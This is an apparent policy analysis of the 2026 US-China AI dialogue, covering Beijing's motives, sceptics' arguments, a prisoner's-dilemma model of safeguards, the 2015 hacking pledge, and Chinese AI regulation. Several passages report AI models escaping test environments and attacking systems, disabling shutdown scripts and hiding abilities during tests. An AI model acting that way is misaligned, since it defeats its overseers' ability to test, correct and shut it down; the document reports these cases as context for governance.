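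Xi told Trump that the phrase meant four things: cooperation as the "mainstay" of the relationship, competition within "proper limits", "manageable differences", and a peace that both could expect to last. He wanted it to guide the relationship for "the next three years and beyond", roughly the rest of Trump's term. Liu finds that the phrase means more to Beijing than to Washington. Americans often use it to mean reducing risk between rival powers. Beijing also takes it to mean that the United States should respect China's "core interests", Taiwan above all, and stop defining the relationship mainly as strategic competition.

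AI and Taiwan fall under different parts of this definition. Taiwan is a difference to be managed, while Xi described AI as a field of both competition and cooperation. If cooperation is to be the mainstay of the relationship, the two countries also need areas to cooperate on. Geopolitechs inferred from the make-up of the Geneva delegation that Beijing saw the 2024 AI talks partly as such a "cooperation pillar". The inference is weaker for 2026 because the Chinese officials now in charge of the talks work on trade.

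If AI is a pillar of this kind, Beijing may value the talks even when they achieve little on safety. It may also suspend them to show displeasure about something else.

### What sets AI apart from Taiwan

Beijing regards Taiwan as part of its territory, so a Chinese leader who compromised on it would be giving up a claim to sovereignty. A promise to warn the United States about an AI accident involves no territory, and China could withdraw it at any time. But sovereignty would become an issue if an agreement gave Americans authority over Chinese companies. Cai writes that China would not accept "being folded passively" into risk assessment or compliance systems that the United States had defined alone. It is therefore easier for the two countries to exchange warnings and test methods than to agree on inspections.

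Chinese state media also group AI with climate change, a problem that both countries have worked on before. Just before the May summit, the People's Daily listed AI safety risks and climate change as challenges that China and the United States share, according to AI Safety in China. Beijing Review's *Beyond political cycles* (2026) paired the two subjects again in October. Like greenhouse gases, a dangerous model can do harm far from the country that produced it, and a government can discuss either problem without admitting fault.

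The climate talks are a less encouraging precedent. China suspended them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Chinese officials still regarded climate change as a shared problem, but they were willing to give up cooperation on it to protest about something that mattered more to them. They could do the same with the AI Dialogue.

#### Equal standing

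Talks between two "AI powers" put China level with the United States, and Chinese officials like to describe the two countries this way. Guo Jiakun called them "two leading AI powers" when he announced the dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House, Xi called both "major countries in AI". CICIR also gives China a rank shared only with the United States, arguing that no other country has the resources to lead on AI governance.

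In *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), three research assistants at Fudan University's AI governance centre conclude from Bessent's remarks in May that Washington had publicly acknowledged China as a peer "capable of standing on equal footing". Bessent had called the two countries AI superpowers, but he had also said that China was substantially behind and that the United States was able to talk because it was in the lead. The Fudan researchers read more equality into his remarks than he had expressed. Both governments could take part in talks while holding different views of their relative standing, as long as neither asked the other to confirm its view.

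#### A leading part in global rules

In October 2023 China published its Global AI Governance Initiative, an 11-point proposal for how the world should manage AI. It sets out the position China argued in Geneva, that the United Nations should have the central role and no small group of countries should write the rules. In January 2024 two Tsinghua researchers, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, suggested that the initiative could be the starting point for a text agreed with the United States. Their article, which CSIS translated as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*, presents it as a statement of concerns that the major powers already share.

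In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang also called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. A year later, at its annual AI conference in Shanghai, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Zhou Bo, a research fellow at Tsinghua, told China Daily that China's international work on AI largely serves the development needs of such countries, through open-source models, infrastructure and training.

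In a May piece with Hass, Kyle Chan of Brookings said he thinks Xi wants China to lead in shaping global AI governance, and that a summit with Trump lets Xi show the world that the two countries are working together. The dialogue could help China send that message even if it produced no rules. After the September summit, Guo called the dialogue "an important pathway for global AI for good and for all" and, in the same answer, again asked for a central role for the UN, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

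China's two ambitions are hard to reconcile. A private arrangement between the two strongest AI countries is close to what the Global AI Governance Initiative opposes. Cai recognizes this problem and warns that global governance cannot become a closed club of a few technological powers. The United States also has ambitions. The Fudan researchers quote Bessent as wanting to put "U.S. values" into best practices for AI and "roll those out to the world". The two governments could share a channel for warnings while competing to set AI rules for other countries.

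#### Control

The Communist Party also has its own reasons to dislike AI that people cannot control. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Any government might say this, but a party that lets no rival organisation challenge it has more to fear than most from software that escapes its owners' control or gives a small group of opponents the power to attack the state.

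Some Chinese writing supports this reading. Wang and Zhu wanted the two countries to fight crime and terrorism together so that irresponsible uses of technology would not disrupt "political stability and public safety". In May 2026 CICIR warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, informational, financial and social problems. Chinese specialists also seem to take the danger more seriously than before. In 2024 Wang and Zhu wrote that the idea of a super AI wiping out humanity had a touch of science fiction, whereas CICIR's warning cited the International AI Safety Report and Anthropic's Mythos. These sources have different authors, so the contrast only suggests a change. China's domestic safety rules and research are better evidence of how far the concern goes.

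The party's interest in control also limits how far it can agree with Washington. In September Xi proposed that the two countries jointly prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. In Beijing, misuse can include speech that the party forbids. When American officials raised misuse in Geneva, they probably had Chinese surveillance in mind. The two governments could agree on the phrase and still disagree about most of what it covers, with exceptions such as a terrorist making a pathogen or an attack on a bank.

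### What Beijing calls divisive

Beijing does say AI divides the two countries, but it blames American policy. The Zhong Sheng commentary accuses "some in the United States" of politicising and weaponising AI, and objects to controls on investment, chips and cloud computing. It says the world does not want an "AI iron curtain". Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown that would also have kept chips from China, and in September the Foreign Ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

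Chinese writers also object to the language of the rivalry. Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) asks whether the two powers can compete without their rivalry hardening into "permanent confrontation". Xiao argues that if each country treats every advance by the other as its own loss, safety cooperation becomes politically difficult just when the two need it most. She also warns against "excessive securitisation", the habit of treating ordinary technology as a national security matter. Cai applies the point to the talks, where she does not want either government to use AI security as a blanket excuse for "securitizing civilian AI", or for treating open models, cloud computing, academic contacts and the movement of researchers as threats.

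State media made the same distinction in November, after the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026), a Global Times report republished by People's Daily Online, contrasted the order with Microsoft's decision to offer a DeepSeek model to its customers. Later that month, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning called for international cooperation on AI governance, in remarks EconoTimes reported under the headline *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue*.

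"Cooperation" in these texts covers much more than safety. The Zhong Sheng commentary mentions risks only in general terms. Its examples of successful cooperation are mostly commercial, such as a computing project by Lenovo and Nvidia, and it describes China as a large market for American companies. American officials usually mean something narrower by cooperation with China on AI, such as keeping powerful models away from terrorists. When Xi says the two countries should not guard against each other, he may be thinking of the chip controls as much as the incident channel.

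Beijing's distinction is also convenient, because it counts every Chinese request as cooperation and every American restriction as confrontation. An American official could instead call those restrictions a normal precaution and the copying of American models hostile. Still, the distinction lets China discuss AI's dangers while the dispute over chips continues, which would be hard if it saw AI as a single dispute.

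### Three explanations of the friendly language

Chinese leaders may speak warmly of AI cooperation because they fear the same dangers Americans do, because talks raise China's standing, or because they want time and relief from American restrictions. These motives can coexist, but each would lead China to behave differently.

| Main motive | What China would do | What would count against this motive |
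|---|---|---|
| Shared fear | Send technical experts, report its own companies' incidents, accept safeguards that slow those companies | China refuses to exchange anything beyond general statements |
| Status | Insist on equal terms, favour leaders' meetings and public announcements, put up with thin content | China makes useful arrangements and keeps quiet about them |
| Time or relief from restrictions | Keep the talks going without firm commitments, raise chips often, lose interest when Washington tightens controls | China makes costly commitments while the controls stay in place |

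#### Shared fear

The timing somewhat supports the first explanation. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official AI talks to resume in January 2026, and Fu Ying raised catastrophic risks in February. Both spoke before Anthropic announced Mythos and before Trump's visit gave China a reason to sound agreeable. In November, *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (Yicai Global, 2026) argued that growing rivalry made work on shared risks more important, as a commentator worried about accidents probably would.

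But Xi's own statements have so far not required China to give anything up. Stan (2026) reports in *'Always under human control'* that a few hours before the September talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is", and that this was "China's position also". Xi did not publicly contradict him. A country can call for human control and still build AI as fast as possible, provided someone can switch it off.

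#### Status

The language of equality and China's insistence that other countries have a voice both fit the second explanation. According to Asia Times, a Global Times commentary said in July that China would earn "the standing it deserves" in shaping AI's rules if it kept to its own path.

Prestige explains China's handling of the results less well. A government that wanted the AI talks mainly for prestige would advertise them, but Xinhua put AI near the end of its list of results from the September summit, and no Chinese official has publicly confirmed the pledge on military AI that Bessent announced in November. Perhaps Beijing does not want other countries to see it making private deals with Washington, because that would hurt its standing among them. If so, a China seeking status might advertise the dialogue and play down the agreements, so its silence is weak evidence against the prestige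 explanation.

#### Time and relief from restrictions

Liu believes that Xi wants "time to strengthen his position" as well as recognition. Chinese analysts also expect a long contest. *US-China summit outcomes; Constructive relationship of strategic stability* (Bishop, 2026) quotes a CICIR essay which says that the two countries have entered a phase of "strategic stalemate", in which mishandling could capsize the relationship. A country that expects to grow stronger during a stalemate has good reason to keep relations calm. The July Global Times commentary accused Washington of playing for time too, by trying to extend its lead.

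It is fairly clear how China would use the time. Chan expects Xi to seek a "floor" under the competition, a limit on how far the United States will go to hold back Chinese AI. Wang and Zhu listed the "misuse of export control tools" among their topics for the dialogue in 2024. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, wrote in July that China "truly cares about" access to technology and looser controls, and predicted "toothless" clauses on risk. In Hürriyet Daily News' *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations rates China's willingness to make and keep strong commitments on AI safety as low.

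Two events in 2026 count against the simplest version of this explanation, that Beijing is offering AI talks in exchange for chips. In May Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to about ten Chinese companies. Nvidia had delivered none when the Fudan researchers wrote later that month, partly because Beijing disliked the conditions, which included a payment to the US government and testing on American soil. China evidently wanted relief only on terms it found acceptable. Then, in November, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten the chip controls three days before Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. If Beijing were trading AI talks for chips, it had reason to withhold something at that meeting, yet by Bessent's account Xi accepted human involvement in military decisions. But China was hosting the APEC summit that week and had other reasons to avoid a public dispute,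 and the pledge, in the versions Bessent gave, may require very little of either country.

#### An incident that only China knows about

Beijing's response to an accident that embarrassed China would reveal more about which of the three motives is strongest than any speech. Suppose a Chinese company's model escapes during a test and enters computers in several countries, and Beijing finds out before anyone abroad does. If Beijing mainly feared the technology, it would warn Washington, because American engineers could help contain the model. If it mainly wanted status, it would be tempted to keep quiet, since a warning would show that it could not control its own companies. If it mainly wanted relief from the chip controls, it would have to consider whether Washington would use the incident to argue for more of them. Beijing could send such a warning through the incident channel, once it exists.

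## The case that rivalry leaves little to agree on

Most American sceptics doubt that talks with China about AI can produce promises that require either country to give anything up, though they do not object to the talks themselves. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies predicted this before the Geneva meeting, in Asia News Network's *Hopes expressed for US-China collaboration on AI* (2024). Washington wanted to work with Beijing on safety while using technology controls to undercut China's progress, and he thought the scope for trade-offs was "minimal and probably nonexistent". He expected the talks to be reduced to a "lowest common denominator" of preventing basic harms, especially military ones.

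His forecast has held up well. Since then the two governments have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, promised an incident channel and, by Bessent's account, agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, but none of these steps clearly limits what either country can build.

Trump voiced a similar doubt after the Beijing summit. According to the Fox News transcript that Geopolitechs printed, he said it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing", and that it "does not really work that way too much". By November he was more hopeful. The day after he met Xi in Shenzhen, he said they were going to do "some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs's LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). But the governments have published no agreed text, and the competition he described in May has not eased.

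### The advantage of going without safeguards

The week before the May summit, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, published *AI Dialogue with China*, which welcomed talks but opposed any formal agreement. The paper argues that a country that breaks an agreement while the other honours it "gains a distinct edge". It also argues that if the United States limited its own AI companies, other countries could catch up with or overtake it.

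In the earlier numerical example, each country faced an expected loss of 1.5 if both guarded their models and 3 if neither did. Now suppose safeguards slow a country's companies so much that a country without safeguards gains 2 at the expense of a rival that has them.

| Expected cost to a country | The other country guards | The other country does not guard |
|---|---|---|
| It guards its models | 1.5 | 6 |
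| It does not guard its models | 1 | 3 |

When the other country guards, the gain of 2 cuts a country's loss from going unguarded from 3 to 1, which is less than the 1.5 it would lose by guarding too. When the other country does not guard, a country loses 6 if it guards and 3 if it doesn't. Each country therefore does better without safeguards whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries drop their safeguards and lose 3 each, although both would prefer to keep them and lose 1.5.

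Reassurance cannot solve the problem if the advantage from dropping safeguards is large enough. If that advantage is worth *g*, a country should keep its safeguards only if it thinks the chance that the other will do the same is above (1 + *g*)/2.5. This threshold reaches 100 percent when *g* is 1.5. Above that, a government does better to drop its safeguards even if it is certain that its rival will keep its own.

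Much therefore depends on how large leaders think the advantage is. Trump told reporters in July that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", as quoted in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026), a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. A president who believes that will accept very little delay for safety.

Some safeguards cause little delay. A company loses few customers by stopping its model from helping to make a pathogen, but it may lose its lead if it waits months before training a stronger model. The sceptics' argument is much stronger against measures that cause long delays. It also weakens as the danger grows. If an attack would do 20 units of damage to each country instead of 10, each country loses 2 units when both guard, while a country that goes unguarded alone loses 4, even after counting what it gains by doing so.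 Each should then guard if it is more than 60 percent sure that the other will.

Governments can also raise the penalty for cheating. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, agrees with the sceptics that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is also constrained. Wagman proposes a pact with shared warning signs and "enforceable brakes". In the table, any penalty above 0.5 would make going unguarded the worse choice against a rival that guards. If the rival discovered the cheating, it could impose such a penalty by dropping its own safeguards. The cheat would gain 0.5 once and then lose an extra 1.5 in every later round.

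### Promises that are hard to check

R Street draws two warnings from history. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships that the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy could build. It appeared to work for about a decade, but Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked, after the others had spent years planning their navies around the limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

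R Street argues that AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". A model's parameter count does not reliably show what it can do, and a research programme that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as one that does not. R Street also thinks the Treasury should not set technical norms for AI. It worries that the finance officials who are negotiating may agree to commitments and metrics because these look like results from a summit.

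The historical cases support the argument less firmly than R Street suggests. Ships were easy to count and Japan left the naval treaty openly, so that case shows that agreements can end but not that cheating is hard to detect. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, so signing probably did not leave it much weaker. The Soviet programme still shows what a government can hide when nobody may inspect its laboratories.

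Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations goes further than R Street. He led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. In May, he wrote in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that any agreement restricting China's AI would be "impossible to verify" and that China would probably not keep it. *Xi Comes to Washington* (Harding 2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, similarly advises American officials to doubt that guardrails they can neither verify nor enforce will "meaningfully constrain Chinese behavior".

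Supporters of the talks can accept most of this, because many of their proposals do not restrict anyone. R Street itself approves of crisis channels such as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which it values for keeping adversaries in contact, and says such a channel would not constrain American AI development. It would object if the AI Dialogue moved from exchanging warnings to setting limits.

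McGuire also approves of the 2024 pledge on nuclear weapons, but calls it "likely a class of one", because he sees no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up. The pledge that Bessent announced in November covers military decisions in general, which seems to contradict him. But Bessent's loosest wording restricts so little that McGuire could fairly say the two governments had again given up nothing they wanted.

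### What China might gain from talking

McGuire believes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to obtain the technology it needs to catch up. He cites the Chinese delegation's complaints about export controls at the Geneva meeting. Supporters of talks, such as the Carnegie Endowment (2026), do not dispute his account of the meeting.

China could also gain time. Harding warns that a "stable" relationship would favour Beijing if it restrained American responses while Chinese pressure continued. He cites analysts who say the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that no longer lacks computing power. If they are right, China would move closer to that point while Washington held back to protect the talks.

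So far Washington does not seem to have held back much. AsiaOne reports that the chip restrictions Washington announced just before the Shenzhen meeting extended to overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power, and that Bessent defended them on his return. Officials may have delayed other measures without saying so, but the talks have not stopped the United States from acting on chips, the issue that matters most to China.

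Another worry is that American experts would give away technical knowledge in talks with China. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, told Semafor in May that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property and that he was not sure China was "a trustworthy partner". The disagreement does not follow party lines, since James Lankford, a Republican, supported talks and Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to them.

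The risk of leaks depends on what the two sides discuss. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University, quoted in *MAD problem*, says the data used to monitor a model's safety is hard to separate from information that helps develop one. The article suggests that the two countries could agree on how to test models and keep the results to themselves. That would protect most secrets, but each government would learn less about the other's models.

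To be believed, a government warning its rival about an incident may have to explain how a model escaped or what weakness it exploited, and those details could also help the rival's engineers. Governments would have to weigh this risk case by case, probably in a hurry.

### A lead instead of an agreement

Bessent has defended both the talks and the American lead. In May he told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" and that the lead was the reason Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). In November he called the lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A lead could protect Americans by letting defenders with stronger models find and repair weaknesses before attackers with weaker ones discover them. It could also help in negotiations, because a country that is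 far behind may accept terms that an equal would refuse.

McGuire turns the second point into a strategy. In May he estimated that China was eight months behind the United States. In his view, that is close enough for Beijing to believe it can catch up, so it will reject any limit that would stop it. He estimates that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then have reason to fear American AI and would welcome even modest limits on it. China would also be more likely to keep its promises, because the United States could use its better models to detect cheating and retaliate.

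McGuire considers two alternatives and rejects both. Washington could let China catch up and hope for good faith, or it could wait for an AI disaster to frighten Beijing into cooperating. The precedent for the second is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. McGuire writes that American and Soviet negotiators had produced nothing of substance on nuclear weapons before the crisis, but agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests within nine months of it. He thinks Chinese leaders are less willing to negotiate partly because they have never been through anything similar.

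This history raises a problem for McGuire's strategy. The United States had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in the years before the crisis, but by his own account that superiority brought no agreement, and the Soviet Union kept building. A wide American lead in AI might frighten Beijing into talks, but it might also persuade Beijing to put everything into closing the gap. McGuire also assumes that a country far enough ahead could detect violations, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that an agreement is impossible to verify.

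A lead also does less against some dangers than others. It would help most in a conflict with the Chinese government, which is McGuire's main concern. It would not keep a terrorist from using a weaker model that was good enough for the purpose. The Carnegie Endowment expected Chinese models to reach abilities comparable to the best American ones soon. A longer lead would give Americans more time to prepare for that but would not prevent it. Being ahead also doesn't protect a country from its own companies' accidents. When OpenAI's models escaped in July, they attacked OpenAI's own systems.

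Mark Beall, writing in the conservative outlet Townhall (2026), starts from the same lead but reaches a different conclusion. He grants that Chinese companies cheat, copy American models and steal chips, but he says a dangerous model from a Chinese company also threatens Beijing, and that this mutual threat holds "even when there is no trust". He thinks the Geneva talks failed because the United States had no leverage in 2024, and that it had leverage by May 2026. He wanted Trump to use that leverage at once to get one sentence acknowledging shared risk and a named official on each side to work out the details. The September texts came close to that sentence but named no officials.

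McGuire and Beall therefore disagree mainly about timing. McGuire accepts that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate, because a biological weapon made with AI could devastate both. He would allow narrow safety talks in the meantime, but he wants the United States to widen its lead before any agreement, and an accident or attack could happen before then.

### The same suspicion in China

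Chinese sceptics describe the talks in nearly the same terms, with the roles reversed. Karman Lucero's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, published by Project Syndicate after the 2024 Geneva meeting, reports that many Chinese experts on AI governance saw the American approach as disingenuous, or as "a gambit to lock China into second place". The dangers Washington wanted to discuss seemed distant to them, while US export controls were already hurting Chinese companies.

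The suspicion persisted into 2026. Shortly before the September summit, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reported that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, had warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. McGuire finds an older version of this suspicion among Chinese military strategists. They have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and have argued that concessions to Washington weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline.

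American officials have given these sceptics grounds for suspicion. Bessent said in May that the United States could hold the talks "because we are in the lead", which the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) called "honest about the power dynamics". McGuire's paper openly recommends combining talks with "maximum pressure" to widen the American lead, which is the plan that Beijing's sceptics suspect.

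Beijing may also doubt that Washington could keep its side of a bargain. Lucero points out that the American government had limited power to regulate private companies' use of AI, and that recent Supreme Court decisions suggested courts might protect code as speech. In May 2026 Bessent still described the leading companies' cooperation with the government as entirely voluntary. An executive order on AI security followed in June, but a promise about American models will still depend on what Washington can require of the companies that make them.

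If both sets of sceptics are right about the other side's motives, one government wants the talks to widen the gap between them and the other wants the talks to narrow it. That would leave little room for a bargain over the pace of development. They could still exchange warnings about accidents, since these do not change who is ahead.

### China's record and the 2015 hacking pledge

American sceptics also argue that China does not keep its word. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, Harding (2026) finds it ironic that Beijing asked both countries in May to "honor our words", given its industrial espionage, its seizure of islands and the smuggling of American chips into China. By September he also cited slow soybean purchases and a faltering deal to buy Boeing aircraft, though late purchases are weak evidence of how China would treat a security agreement.

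A closer precedent is the promise that Xi and President Barack Obama made in September 2015 to stop stealing companies' secrets by hacking. Like a promise about AI safeguards, it concerned software, secrecy and commercial advantage. *A New Old Threat*, a 2018 Council on Foreign Relations paper by Segal and Laskai, recounts what led to it. Chinese hackers had spent years taking designs and trade secrets from American companies in industries such as aerospace. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with stealing from Westinghouse, U.S. Steel and others. In the summer of 2015 news reports suggested that Obama was about to impose sanctions, which would have overshadowed Xi's first summit in Washington. Beijing quickly sent Meng Jianzhu, a senior Communist Party official, to negotiate.

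The two presidents announced the result on 25 September. According to the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for commercial advantage. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rennack and Theohary for the Congressional Research Service, records that they also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious hacking, promote norms for behaviour in cyberspace and set up a high-level dialogue. Xi also mentioned a hotline. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?"

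The pledge did not cover ordinary spying. Each government could still hack the other for national security, and Segal and Laskai note that this left it unclear whether the pledge covered defence contractors and technologies with both civilian and military uses. At the same press conference, Xi said that China did not intend to pursue "militarization" of the disputed Spratly Islands, where it has since built military bases.

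#### The fall in intrusions

The best public measurements come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by FireEye, an American security company that investigated break-ins for its clients. FireEye followed 72 groups that it believed were based in China or served Chinese state interests. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 intrusions by these groups into victims' networks, 182 of them in the United States. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reads FireEye's chart as showing 60 to 70 active intrusions a month in 2014 and fewer than 10 a month from autumn 2015.

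Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping the pledge. But the decline in hacking had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye saw a further drop just before Xi's visit and thought Beijing might have cut back to avoid bad publicity. It attributed the longer decline to Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure, and treated the agreement as one event among these changes.

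The hacking did not stop either. Between September 2015 and June 2016, FireEye saw 13 of the groups break into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan, including semiconductor makers. Some of these intrusions may have served military purposes, which the pledge allowed. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so part of the decline may have come from hackers becoming harder to detect.

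#### The American charge of violation

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China was "well beyond the bounds today of the agreement" on cyber espionage, but also said that attacks had dropped "dramatically" since 2015 (Reuters, *U.S. accuses China of violating cyber espionage agreement*).

In December, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein announced charges against Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong, whom prosecutors linked to a hacking group called APT10 and to China's Ministry of State Security. The charges, which no court had tested, alleged that the group had broken into companies that manage other firms' data and through them reached clients in at least a dozen countries. In his speech, published by the U.S. Department of Justice as *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said the alleged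 hacking violated China's 2015 commitment.

#### What each camp takes from it

Segal and Laskai offer two explanations for why the hacking resumed. The first is that Beijing never meant to stop. It was already moving the work from noisy military units to more skilled hackers at the Ministry of State Security, and it got diplomatic credit for a lull that would have happened anyway. The second is that Beijing kept the pledge while relations were good, then saw little reason to continue once the first Trump administration imposed tariffs and restricted Chinese investment. Chinese attacks on other countries, particularly in Southeast Asia, rose in 2015 as those on the United States fell, so China's restraint seems to have depended on diplomacy.

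Sceptics can use either explanation, since the first implies that China deceived the United States and the second that its promises last only as long as the goodwill behind them. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reported that some Obama officials saw the decline as proof that their approach had worked. The GCSP commentary also counts cyber threats among those that rivals have managed to contain. Joyce's remarks give this view some support, because he described fewer attacks than before the pledge even while accusing China of breaking it.

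The pledge is therefore weak evidence that China keeps agreements, but fairly good evidence that it responds to pressure, since it faced sanctions and a spoiled summit when it made the promise. Nobody has publicly threatened a comparable penalty for breaking a promise about AI.

The United States also knew roughly how China was behaving after 2015, because private companies investigated break-ins and could count them. A failure to warn about an escaped AI model might be discovered the same way, once the victim traced the model to its source. But if a Chinese company skipped a safety test it had promised to run, there might be no victim to notice the omission.

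## Whether China takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously

If Chinese officials fear dangerous AI models for their own reasons, they will want companies to test for those dangers, so a Chinese promise to run safety tests would have some credibility even without American inspectors. Speeches are weak evidence of such fear because officials give up nothing by making them. Rules that bind companies, public test results and delayed releases are better evidence because they all involve some sacrifice.

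By that standard China's record is mixed. Its regulators have written about AI escaping human control since 2024, in more detail each year, and its scientists test models for signs of it. But the rules companies must obey mainly cover content and user protection, and half of China's leading developers recently went a year without publishing any safety test results.

Chinese statements about AI safety are also hard to interpret because *anquan* means both safety and security. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of observations from that July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, explains that the word has more often referred to public safety and social stability than to misuse or loss of control. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may want to prevent a model from escaping its developers' control, or to prevent a chatbot from criticising the Communist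 Party.

### What the law requires

China has regulated AI piece by piece. Domino Theory (2026), a news site, describes three sets of binding rules from 2021 to 2023. The rules on algorithms require companies to promote "Core Socialist Values". The rules on deepfakes require them to identify users, label content and dispel rumours. The rules on generative AI make companies responsible for what their services produce, and require them to submit models to the Cyberspace Administration for content tests before public release.

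Beijing therefore has a compulsory check on new models, while the nearest American equivalent is voluntary. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers may give the US government up to 30 days to test a model, and Domino Theory notes that the government will review only closed models. But the Chinese check so far looks for forbidden content, which seems to reflect what worried regulators in 2023. A model could pass it and still help someone break into a power station. Regulators could add tests for hacking or biological weapons to the same procedure without creating a new institution.

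In October 2025 China's legislature added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, committing the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure and to improve ethical rules, risk monitoring and supervision. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the clause creates no new legal requirements. The newsletter also found that a Chinese standard on responding to AI emergencies barely mentions the risks of frontier models. That is a problem for the incident channel, because Chinese officials would need to recognise a serious incident before they could report it.

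Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) covers two binding measures from April 2026 that show what regulators enforce and how far they will go. One regulates AI companions, chatbots that offer a continuing emotional relationship. It forbids companies to offer virtual partners to minors, but it replaces an earlier demand that a human take over when a user seems suicidal with a looser duty to intervene. Companies would have found the earlier demand hard to meet at scale. The regulators relaxed a requirement that would have placed a heavy burden on industry, even though the danger plainly worries them.

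The other measure comes closer to addressing catastrophic risk. It requires universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin, and some high-risk projects need a further review by outside experts. An earlier draft asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the final text removed that exception. A committee could use this power to stop a dangerous experiment, but whether any does so depends on standards that two state-linked bodies are still writing.

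The courts may add some pressure on AI companies to prevent harm. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on who pays when AI does harm. For generative AI software, a victim must show that the provider was at fault. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. But companies pay damages only after the harm occurs, so liability does little to prevent a disaster too large for any company to pay for.

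China has no general AI law. By April 2026, three groups of Chinese legal scholars had proposed one, while two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" or that such a law was inadvisable. The US government is no more eager for such a law, and in September both governments signed the Carolina Principles, a G20 text that discourages legislation specific to AI.

### What regulators only recommend

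Chinese regulators write most directly about catastrophe in the AI Safety Governance Framework, which carries no penalties. A national standards committee, TC260, has published a new version each September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the Cyberspace Administration guided the latest version and that one of the agency's technical centres helped draft it. The framework is therefore much closer to an official view than a scholar's article is.

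The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces how the language changed. In version 1.0, the drafters wrote that they could not rule out a future AI that gained resources by itself, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. In version 2.0, from September 2025, they added that such a system might first make a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, and they adopted a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the regulator's website, this principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. The Carnegie Endowment called version 2.0 a "comprehensive articulation" of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

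TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) no longer treats loss of control over AI as hypothetical. It cites industry reports of models that disabled their shutdown scripts, hid their abilities after noticing a test, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It says that AI has begun to improve itself at an accelerating pace, and that people should watch whether AI will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. It also proposes work on shared norms for catastrophic risks.

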